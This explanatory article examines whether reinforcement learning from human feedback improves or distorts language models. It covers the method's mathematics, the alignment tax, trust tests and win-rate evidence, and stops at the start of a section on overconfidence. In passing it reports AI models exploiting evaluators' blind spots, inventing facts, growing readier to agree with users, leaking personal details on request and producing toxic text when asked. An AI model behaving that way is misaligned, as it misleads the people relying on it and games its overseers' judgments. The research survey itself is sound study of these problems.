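# Is RLHF an Improvement or a Costly Distortion? The Dispute Among Machine Learning Researchers

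## What is RLHF, and what is the disagreement about?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People pick the better answers from several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the method famous at the end of 2022. The next summer, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called it a key part of the training of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

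Machine learning researchers mostly agree on how RLHF works but disagree about whether it makes a model better or worse. Defenders credit it with turning text predictors into useful assistants. Critics hold that it makes models overconfident and repetitive, merges the views of people who disagree, and rewards answers for looking good. Measurement can settle some of these disputes. The others are harder to settle because the two sides often compare the trained model with different things, and seeing how those comparisons differ takes a little mathematics.

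### Where the method came from

RLHF began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Atari players and simulated robots on tasks for which nobody had a good reward formula, such as a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. The team asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and the comparisons proved just as useful.

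Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers picked the best of four story continuations or four summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts, with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then widened the task to almost anything that customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. The result, InstructGPT, was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Most later descriptions of RLHF follow its training recipe.

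### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A model with only this training is a *base model*, and any later training is *post-training*.

A base model can hold a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) shows how GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The model wrote more prompts, asking for explanations of the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a 6 year old. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was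 predicting how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. A page with one such request may well contain a list of them, so the continuation was reasonable as text prediction.

A model often contains the relevant knowledge before post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only Bush's name and dates in office.

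The usual remedy starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote many of the answers, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. For the moon-landing prompt, a contractor would write a few sentences that a small child could understand, and training would raise the probability of those sentences token by token. After enough examples, the model answers requests instead of extending them.

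Stiennon and colleagues gave several reasons for going beyond imitation. Imitation does not distinguish a serious departure from the example, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different synonym. It also trains the model to give probability to every human example, including the poor ones. And it is often easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Any training on such judgments is called *preference tuning*. RLHF is the form with three steps: collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

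### Comparisons become a score

For the comparisons, the model writes several answers to each prompt and labellers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to gather data. Suppose the SFT model gives three kinds of answer to the moon-landing prompt (the answers and their numbers are invented for illustration):

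- Answer A is plain. Astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket, walked on it and came home.
- Answer B gives the same facts, with a friendly opening and a comparison to a long car journey.
- Answer C wanders off into gravity.

The *reward model* turns the rankings into a single number for each answer. It is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer now outputs a score in place of token probabilities. To connect scores with choices, the method assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*: the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores,

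P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.2, the formula predicts that people pick B about 55% of the time. If C scores 0, people pick A over C about 73% of the time. Only the gaps matter. Adding five points to every score changes no prediction.

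Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

averaged over all the pairs. The loss is small when the preferred answer already scores much higher, and large when the scores point the wrong way. If 55 labellers in 100 choose B over A, the average loss is lowest when B leads by 0.2. The score therefore records how reliably people choose one answer over another, on the assumption, which critics dispute, that a single scale can describe everybody's choices.

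### The score becomes a target

In the last step, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels for this step. Its algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the model.

Chasing the score alone goes badly. Ziegler and colleagues noted that optimising a sentiment score with no constraint would lead to incoherent text. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p₀ for the starting model's probabilities and p for those of the model in training. The objective for a given prompt is to maximise

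average reward under p − λ × KL(p ‖ p₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model gives. It equals zero when the two distributions match and is positive otherwise. The weight λ determines how heavily this movement is penalised, so a small λ means stronger optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

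This objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues had already written down in 2019. The best possible distribution, call it q, is

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. Substitute q into the objective and it rearranges to λ log Z − λ KL(p ‖ q). The first term is the same whatever p is. The second subtracts a divergence that can never be negative, so the maximum comes exactly where p equals q.

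Now give the three answers starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.

| | Start | Reward | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (plain) | 50% | 1.0 | 53% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Answer B (friendly) | 30% | 1.2 | 39% | 82% | 99.8% |
| Answer C (gravity) | 20% | 0 | 8% | under 0.001% | nil |

The percentages in the λ = 1 column come from multiplying 0.5 by exp(1.0), 0.3 by exp(1.2) and 0.2 by exp(0), which gives 1.36, 1.00 and 0.20, and then dividing each result by their sum, 2.56. At this setting, training mainly makes the rambling answer rare, as anyone would want. At λ = 0.1, the exponents become 10, 12 and 0, and answer B appears more than four times as often as answer A, even though people prefer B to A only 55% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that with no penalty, the top-scoring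 answer gets all the probability.

This follows from the objective. A model that always gave answer B would earn a reward of 1.2, with a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), also about 1.2. At λ = 1 the penalty cancels the reward, so leaving the model unchanged, which scores 0.86, is far better. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.12, so always giving B scores 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the same formula differently, treating the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence about what people prefer. The exact solution is then the updated belief. On this reading, RLHF looks much less like a distortion, because beliefs should change when evidence comes in. But exp(r/0.1) is exp(r) to the tenth power, so choosing λ = 0.1 over λ = 1 amounts to counting the same evidence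 ten times. Whether that is too much depends on what the answers are for.

Real training is more complicated than the toy case. Ziegler and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, but the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. They found a clear gap between their trained models and the theoretical best after two million samples, though longer training mostly closed it. InstructGPT's objective included an extra term for ordinary text prediction, to limit the *alignment tax*, meaning ability lost on other tasks. Its penalty measured distance from the SFT model, so even a huge λ would have brought back only the SFT model, which had already moved away from the base model.

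### DPO and RLVR

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the probabilities: r(y) = λ log(q(y) / p₀(y)) + λ log Z. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The difference then goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the language model learns from the labelled pairs by ordinary gradient descent. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF. In theory it aims at the same q, so the arithmetic in the table applies to it too.

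*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a program that checks the answer. The program might compare a final number with the known solution or run code against tests, but no program can check whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old. Lambert treats RLVR as a separate branch of post-training, suited to domains where such checks exist.

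Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, people began casually using "RLHF" to mean all of post-training. This confuses the dispute, because a chatbot may behave differently from its base model due to SFT, preference tuning, RLVR or some mixture. Comparing the two models alone doesn't show which is responsible.

### Distorted compared with what?

To call a change a distortion is to have some undistorted thing in mind. Participants in this dispute have at least three: the base model's probabilities, the truth, and what the affected people want. (Voting theorists use "distortion" for a particular ratio, which measures how much average benefit a decision method can lose in the worst case. Here the word has its ordinary meaning.)

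One way to judge RLHF is by how far it moves a model from the base model's probabilities. A base model is, roughly, a record of how people write. If many writers explain a thing one way and some another, its answers should vary in about the same proportions. By this standard RLHF distorts by design, because the exact solution to its objective differs from the starting distribution whenever some responses earn higher rewards than others. Someone who uses a model to simulate public opinion, or to draft twenty different openings for a novel, has good reason to object. But the record also includes insults, errors and invented facts. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls the imitation objective itself misaligned because it rewards a model for reproducing text that people would rather it didn't.

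Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should be able to describe the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Accurately predicting what people write is thus quite different from making accurate statements about the world, and training a model to depart from the base model's predictions may make it more truthful. It also may not, because the reward model learns from approval, and Casper and colleagues stress that a model can exploit any difference between what is good and what evaluators rate as good.

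**What the affected people want** depends on who counts as affected. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group. Its labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled the hard cases. The prompts came mostly from customers. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the selection towards the company's own networks. The paper does not claim that these were the right people to ask, and it says that satisfying everyone's preferences at once is impossible.

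The same change can be good by one of these standards and bad by another. If RLHF cuts the misconception from 50% of answers to 5%, the model becomes a worse record of what people believe and a better source of fact. Most users would presumably be pleased, though those who hold the belief may not be. In the shift from answer A to answer B at λ = 0.1, both answers are true, so there is no objection on grounds of truth, but the change from the starting model is drastic. Judged by what people want, the result is mixed. Everyone who dislikes the ramble about gravity gains, but the 45% who would have picked the plain answer now seldom see it. Whether that loss is trivial depends on how much they care, which a choice between two answers does not record.

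After training on 60,000 human labels, the summarisers of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The untuned model had paraphrased far more often, so the training removed a good deal of variety. It also made the summaries much more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 6 of 30 on both for the untuned model. The labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the researchers had wanted a richer kind of summary, and suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. Their suspicion looks well founded, since the same labellers liked it even better when a program simply copied the first three sentences.

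People who share a standard can still disagree about whether a fault belongs to RLHF or only to one way of running it. Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different method. Answer B's dominance in the toy example looks tractable, because a developer could raise λ. The summarisers' copying came instead from what the labellers rewarded. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and constantly checked that they agreed with the researchers. That works as long as the researchers themselves can tell a good answer from a bad one. Casper and colleagues class the selection of representative evaluators as a tractable problem, but they consider it a fundamental problem that people can be misled.

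## What has RLHF improved, and is it more than style?

The main evidence for RLHF comes from studies in which people compared answers from models trained with it to answers from other models. They often preferred a small model with RLHF to a much larger one without it. Sceptics reply that the small model had only learned to present its knowledge more attractively. To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before it, and the early studies did so only in part.

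### Small models that beat large ones

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the people who posted them. A model trained with RLHF won 61% of these comparisons with only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). A supervised model with 12 billion parameters (according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*) won 43%.

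Some of this advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of their lead over the supervised models. But after a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. They gave full marks to 45% of its summaries, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human authors. The RLHF model also did well on news articles without being fine-tuned on them, and nearly matched a model that had been.

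Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had rewarded copying, so it matters whether these labellers were better judges of summaries. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose prompts had not been used in its training. They compared it with plain GPT-3, with the SFT model, and with GPT-3 given a prompt that put it in an instruction-following mode. The last comparison was a serious test, because two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than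 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3.

These comparisons count SFT's gains as RLHF's. A fairer comparison is between InstructGPT and the SFT model of the same size. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, so RLHF added a good deal that they liked beyond what imitation had achieved.

The best-known improvement in the study came from imitation, and RLHF reversed part of it. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. The SFT model, which had imitation training but no RLHF, made things up less often than InstructGPT.

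Whether InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction the difference disappeared, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. This suggests that InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. On tests of social bias, it was no better than GPT-3.

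InstructGPT could also be too accommodating or hedge too much. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it mentioned experts who believe that this helps the brain out of its altered state. It also said that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about what it knew.

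### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF alone made their model worse than GPT-3 on standard tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible continuations of a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Adding ordinary text prediction to the training objective reduced all of these losses, with little effect on labellers' preferences. The model then scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still below it on the other tests.

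Increasing the KL penalty coefficient λ worked less well. It greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024), a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests this is because the penalty only covers answers to the training prompts, and a large model has enough parameters to change substantially elsewhere while satisfying it. Those prompts included customers' requests for stories and ideas, and a model's answers to them are a poor measure of how well it can still read a passage from DROP.

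The alignment tax also depends on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did modestly better on tests that gave them no worked examples, and about as well as before on tests that included them.

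That did not solve the problem. Alibaba's team reported in 2023 that DPO had improved its Qwen models in human judgment but lowered their benchmark scores. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes DPO runs that left models worse than the SFT models they started from. A learning rate (the size of each training step) of one millionth often did substantial damage, and the best results frequently came at a tenth of that. In these runs, at least, the decline seems to be due to the training settings.

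### Five tests of trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) checked more broadly for side effects in *More RLHF, More Trust?* They trained four base models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public human preference data. They first used SFT on the preferred answers, then either PPO or DPO, and tested the models at each stage.

| Property | Test | Result after PPO or DPO | Where the change came from |
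|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue sentences that tend to draw toxic text | No clear change | SFT raised it slightly, then PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Stereotyping | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% | Mostly SFT |
| Ethics | Say whether 983 wrong actions are wrong | Share of wrong actions missed fell from 57% to 38% (PPO) or 40% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
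| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 questions | Accuracy fell by 25% on average | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details given earlier in the conversation | Leaks rose by 12% on average | Mostly PPO and DPO |

Only one of the five measures clearly improved. The ethics and stereotyping results may have the same cause. The right answer was always yes in the ethics test, where every action was wrong, and always no in the stereotyping test. A model that had simply become readier to say yes would therefore do better on the first and worse on the second. Li and colleagues suspect that a growing tendency to agree with users explains the stereotyping result. If they are right, the gain in ethics may be little evidence of better moral judgment.

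It is also hard to tell which part of training is to blame. SFT caused most of the loss in truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping, but it used answers that people had preferred to others, so the model learned their preferences without any reinforcement learning. Some of those answers were bad. One, responding to a question about whether blonde people are really dumb, began by stating that some stereotypes are well-founded. A developer can leave such examples out. The rise in privacy leaks is more clearly due to preference tuning itself. A plausible explanation is that the comparisons reward doing what the user asks, and here the user asks for a phone number.

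The fall in truthfulness conflicts with the InstructGPT results. On the same set of questions, which invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Model size may partly explain the conflict, because the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. Li and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model was only a little better than GPT-3.5 on these questions and improved greatly after RLHF. The training data also differed, so none of these studies establishes how much of the conflict is due to size.

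### Was the ability there all along?

People who think that RLHF changes little of substance often cite another result from the same OpenAI report. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams to GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%, so RLHF did not noticeably improve its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and law. The report also shows that RLHF worsened the model's calibration, which the next section covers.

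In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from text prediction, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. To test it, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference tuning. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

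LIMA evidently learned a lot from a thousand examples. But people still strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time, and the models were built on different base models. The results don't isolate what preference tuning would have added to LIMA.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by dropping fine-tuning. They gave base models a short instruction and as few as three fixed examples of good answers. On their tests, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat versions tuned with SFT or RLHF. They also compared each token in the tuned models' answers with what the base model would have written next. At most positions the two models had the same first choice, and many of the exceptions were stylistic, such as transitions and disclaimers.

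The token count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a difference at one token in twenty can decide whether the user gets an answer at all. At each position the base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far, so it only had to continue a good answer. In the moon-landing example, GPT-3 went wrong at the start by writing another prompt. If someone had supplied the first sentence of a good explanation, it might well have continued sensibly.

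A little evidence also comes from inside a model. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied internal activity from a tuned version of a small Llama model into its base version. Copying a single middle layer made the base model favour the answers that people preferred, and four directions within a layer were enough to reproduce nearly the full effect. This fits the idea that tuning changes a small part of the model and leaves most of it alone. But the study covered only one pair of models and 80 comparisons, and a small internal change can still change behaviour a lot.

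Even if the hypothesis is broadly right and post-training adds little knowledge, it could still improve the answers a great deal. Meta's developers gave an example when they released Llama 3, in a passage that Interconnects reproduces. They said the model sometimes produced the right chain of steps for a hard reasoning question but could not reliably select it, and that training on preferences taught it to do so. A model that solves a problem in three attempts out of ten has, in some sense, the ability to solve it. Raising that to nine in ten would add no new ability in that sense, but someone who asks once would be far more likely to get a right answer, and few users would call that a change of style.

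### What the preference stage adds

Researchers need the intermediate models to see what each stage of post-training did, but few developers release them. The Allen Institute for AI did so with *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). The largest Tülu 3 model started from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The preference stage used DPO instead of three-step RLHF, and language models judged the responses, a job people had done for InstructGPT.

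| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Varied reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Programming, stricter checks (HumanEval+) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
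| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Chat answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety (six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the average of the ten scores by about two points, nearly all of it from the chat score, which rose by 19.4 points. The other nine rose by a total of 2.3 points. Among those, the model improved at following precise instructions and at general knowledge, but lost 3.5 points in competition mathematics and 2.2 in safety. RLVR more than made up the loss in mathematics.

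These figures give some support to the view that preference tuning mostly changes style. PopQA scores hardly changed, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts for factual knowledge. The gain on IFEval is harder to dismiss as style, because a program checks whether an answer meets a requirement such as a word limit. But that gain is small compared with the gain in chat, and researchers disagree about what the chat score means.

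### What a win rate measures

AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers to the same request. A model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its answer. Preference tuning trains a model to win this kind of comparison, so a higher win rate primarily shows that the training worked, not necessarily that the answers improved in any other way.

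This also applies to InstructGPT, whose main result was its win rate among the labellers who produced its training data. Ouyang and colleagues saw the problem and hired a second group, who had produced none of that data. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This rules out the possibility that the model merely learned the first group's quirks, but both groups could still share a weakness, such as a preference for answers that only look thorough.

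A win rate is good evidence of what people want, which is one of the standards in this dispute. If the judges are the people who will use the model, and they can judge what they see, the win rate measures what the developer is after. It is much weaker evidence of whether the responses are true. When a language model replaces the human judges, the win rate is only indirect evidence of what people want.

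In that case the scores can become absurd. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the same book, Lambert describes a 2024 paper whose 7-billion-parameter model outscored versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Lambert considers such a result impossible across a comprehensive set of tests and notes that few people used models of this kind. One known cause is that judges favour long answers, which AlpacaEval now corrects for. The Tülu 3 chat scores include this correction, so longer answers alone do not explain their 19.4-point rise.

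In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked whether preference tuning was needed when a language model supplies the feedback. Many open models at the time were first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, then preference-tuned with GPT-4 as the judge. The second step usually helped a lot, but it also introduced a better model, so the team tried training on GPT-4's answers from the start.

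Researchers fine-tuned several base models on answers written by GPT-4, with no preference tuning. On AlpacaEval, these models matched or beat models trained on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's judgments. Adding GPT-4's feedback after training on its answers brought little further improvement. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. On this evidence, most of the gains that developers had credited to feedback came from learning from a stronger model.

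This result is surprising because the test favoured feedback, since GPT-4 judged both the training pairs and the final answers. But imitation also had an advantage. Interconnects notes that GPT-4 tends to favour answers that resemble its own in length and style, and a model trained to copy GPT-4 will write answers like that. Both methods trained models towards GPT-4's preferences, and the win rates show that imitation met those preferences at least as well as feedback did.

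Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their finding to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but comparing can be harder for a language model because it has to process both answers before choosing. A better teacher is also not available to every developer, since the answers of a stronger model can be used to train a smaller one but not to train the strongest.

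### When imitation runs out

*Olmo 3* (2025), also from the Allen Institute for AI, reports an experiment that avoids the trouble with win rates because it uses mathematics and programming problems, whose answers can be checked. The team took a reasoning model that had already been through extensive SFT and trained it to imitate good answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Its scores fell on every test.

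They then paired each of the same answers with an answer to the same problem from a far weaker Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and used DPO to train their model to prefer the stronger model's answer. This time the scores in mathematics and code rose strongly. The model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers after it had stopped improving by imitating the good ones. A better teacher therefore can't explain every gain from preference tuning, since both runs used the same teacher.

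The benefit lasted into the next stage, when the team ran the same RLVR training on both the SFT model and the DPO model. The SFT model did not overtake the DPO model on any test, though it matched it on some tests that the training targeted and nearly caught up on a hard mathematics competition.

No person judged these pairs. The team assumed that the larger model's answers were better, and on average they presumably were. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that learning from comparisons can do more than imitation. Like much recent work on preference tuning, however, it provides no evidence about human feedback in particular.

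The balance between stages also varies between recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe built on the base version of the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, gives SFT the main role. Its developers found that a strong SFT model already has broad abilities, which later reinforcement learning refines rather than builds from scratch. The resulting model beat the official GLM-4.5-Air release on every benchmark they reported except one for creative writing. Olmo 3 had both a long SFT stage and a useful preference stage, so the two are compatible.

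### Why reinforcement learning might beat imitation

Imitation (SFT) and RLHF measure the distance between a model p and its target in opposite directions. SFT minimises KL(examples ‖ p), which is an average over the answers in the training data. RLHF minimises KL(p ‖ q), which is an average over the model's own answers. Here q is the exact solution from the previous section.

The difference matters when some examples are bad. Suppose that 10% of the example answers contain an invented fact. The ideal model for SFT also invents facts in 10% of its answers, because its distance from the examples is then zero. A model that did so in only 1% of its answers would have a distance of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14, and SFT would push it back towards 10%. Suppose also that a reward model gives sound answers a score of 1 and invented ones a score of 0. If RLHF starts from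 the model that imitates the examples, with λ = 0.5, its ideal model invents facts about 1.5% of the time. This reduction depends on the reward model recognising invented facts.

Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural language processing, describes several arguments that training a model to copy good answers is not enough. One is that examples only show a model what to do, while reinforcement learning can also penalize the mistakes it tends to make. Another, which Goldberg credits to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, is that copying can teach a model to make things up. Training on a labeller's correct answer teaches the model to state what it knows only if it has already learned the fact in question. Otherwise, it learns to state things it has no grounds for.

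Reinforcement learning can in principle reward a model for answering only when it is likely enough to be right. For example, a scoring scheme could give 1 point for a right answer, take away 2 for a wrong one, and give nothing for "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt is worth p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above two thirds. The best policy is therefore to answer above that threshold and say "I don't know" below it.

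InstructGPT did not bear out this argument, since it made things up more often than the SFT model did. A likely reason is that its rewards were very different from those in the example. Labellers ranked answers by overall quality, and an invented detail that they failed to notice did not lower the model's reward.

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning copes well with new situations. Chu and colleagues (2025), cited in Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026), trained a model to navigate streets using directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Before this training, the model's accuracy on the test was 80.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

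A possible explanation is that a model in reinforcement learning practises on its own answers, so of the many ways to do well at a new task, it tends to find one close to what it already does. Lambert cites a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that how much a model forgets is closely related to its KL divergence from its starting point. Training on the model's own answers accounted for all of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT. This supports RLHF with PPO more than it supports DPO, which often learns from a fixed set of answers by other models. In the navigation experiment, a program supplied the rewards, so there was no human judgment for the model to exploit.

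In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with SFT. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and to follow instructions, then tested them on news articles and unfamiliar kinds of instruction. RLHF generalised better than SFT, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data, but it also made the answers less varied. A language model judged the quality of the output, so some of the earlier doubts about win rates apply. Even so, the result agrees with Stiennon and colleagues' finding, based on human judges, that their Reddit summariser also did very well on news articles.

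### The defence of style

Lambert argues that changes of style matter. People value style highly, and a new telling of familiar material can become a bestseller. Style is also hard to separate from information. In the moon-landing example, adding a comparison to a long car journey is a change of style, but it may determine whether a six-year-old understands the answer. Lambert adds that RLHF would still be valuable if it only made models more fun to use, and he attributes the popularity of Meta's Llama 3 chat models partly to their livelier personality.

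Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Both come from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, one before DPO and one after. The SFT model wrote four paragraphs of prose. The DPO model wrote a longer answer with a five-point numbered list, four applications and four challenges, nearly all under bold headings, and it is more tiring to read. Lambert considers the information similar, but only the second answer explains that the system infers a reward function from comparisons between pairs, which is central to the method.

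Lambert also criticizes developers who chased chat scores. In Lambert's view, they often took preference tuning much too far, which made their models worse at mathematics and programming, and they published results that ranged from misleading to meaningless. Lambert's example of handling this trade-off well is Starling Beta, a small model from 2024. Preference tuning lengthened its answers and moved it up ten places on Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models. The Olmo 3 team faced the same trade-off and released a version of its model that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning than the versions with the highest chat scores.

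## Does RLHF make models overconfident?

Someone who asks a model about a drug dose or a point of law often can't check the answer, so they need some sign of how likely it is to be right. The model's confidence is a useful sign if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, when a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time.

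Critics say that RLHF makes well-calibrated models overconfident. In most measurements, chat models are more overconfident than their base models. It is much less clear how much of this comes from RLHF rather than the rest of post-training, and some researchers doubt that the usual graphs show any loss of knowledge.

### Measuring overconfidence

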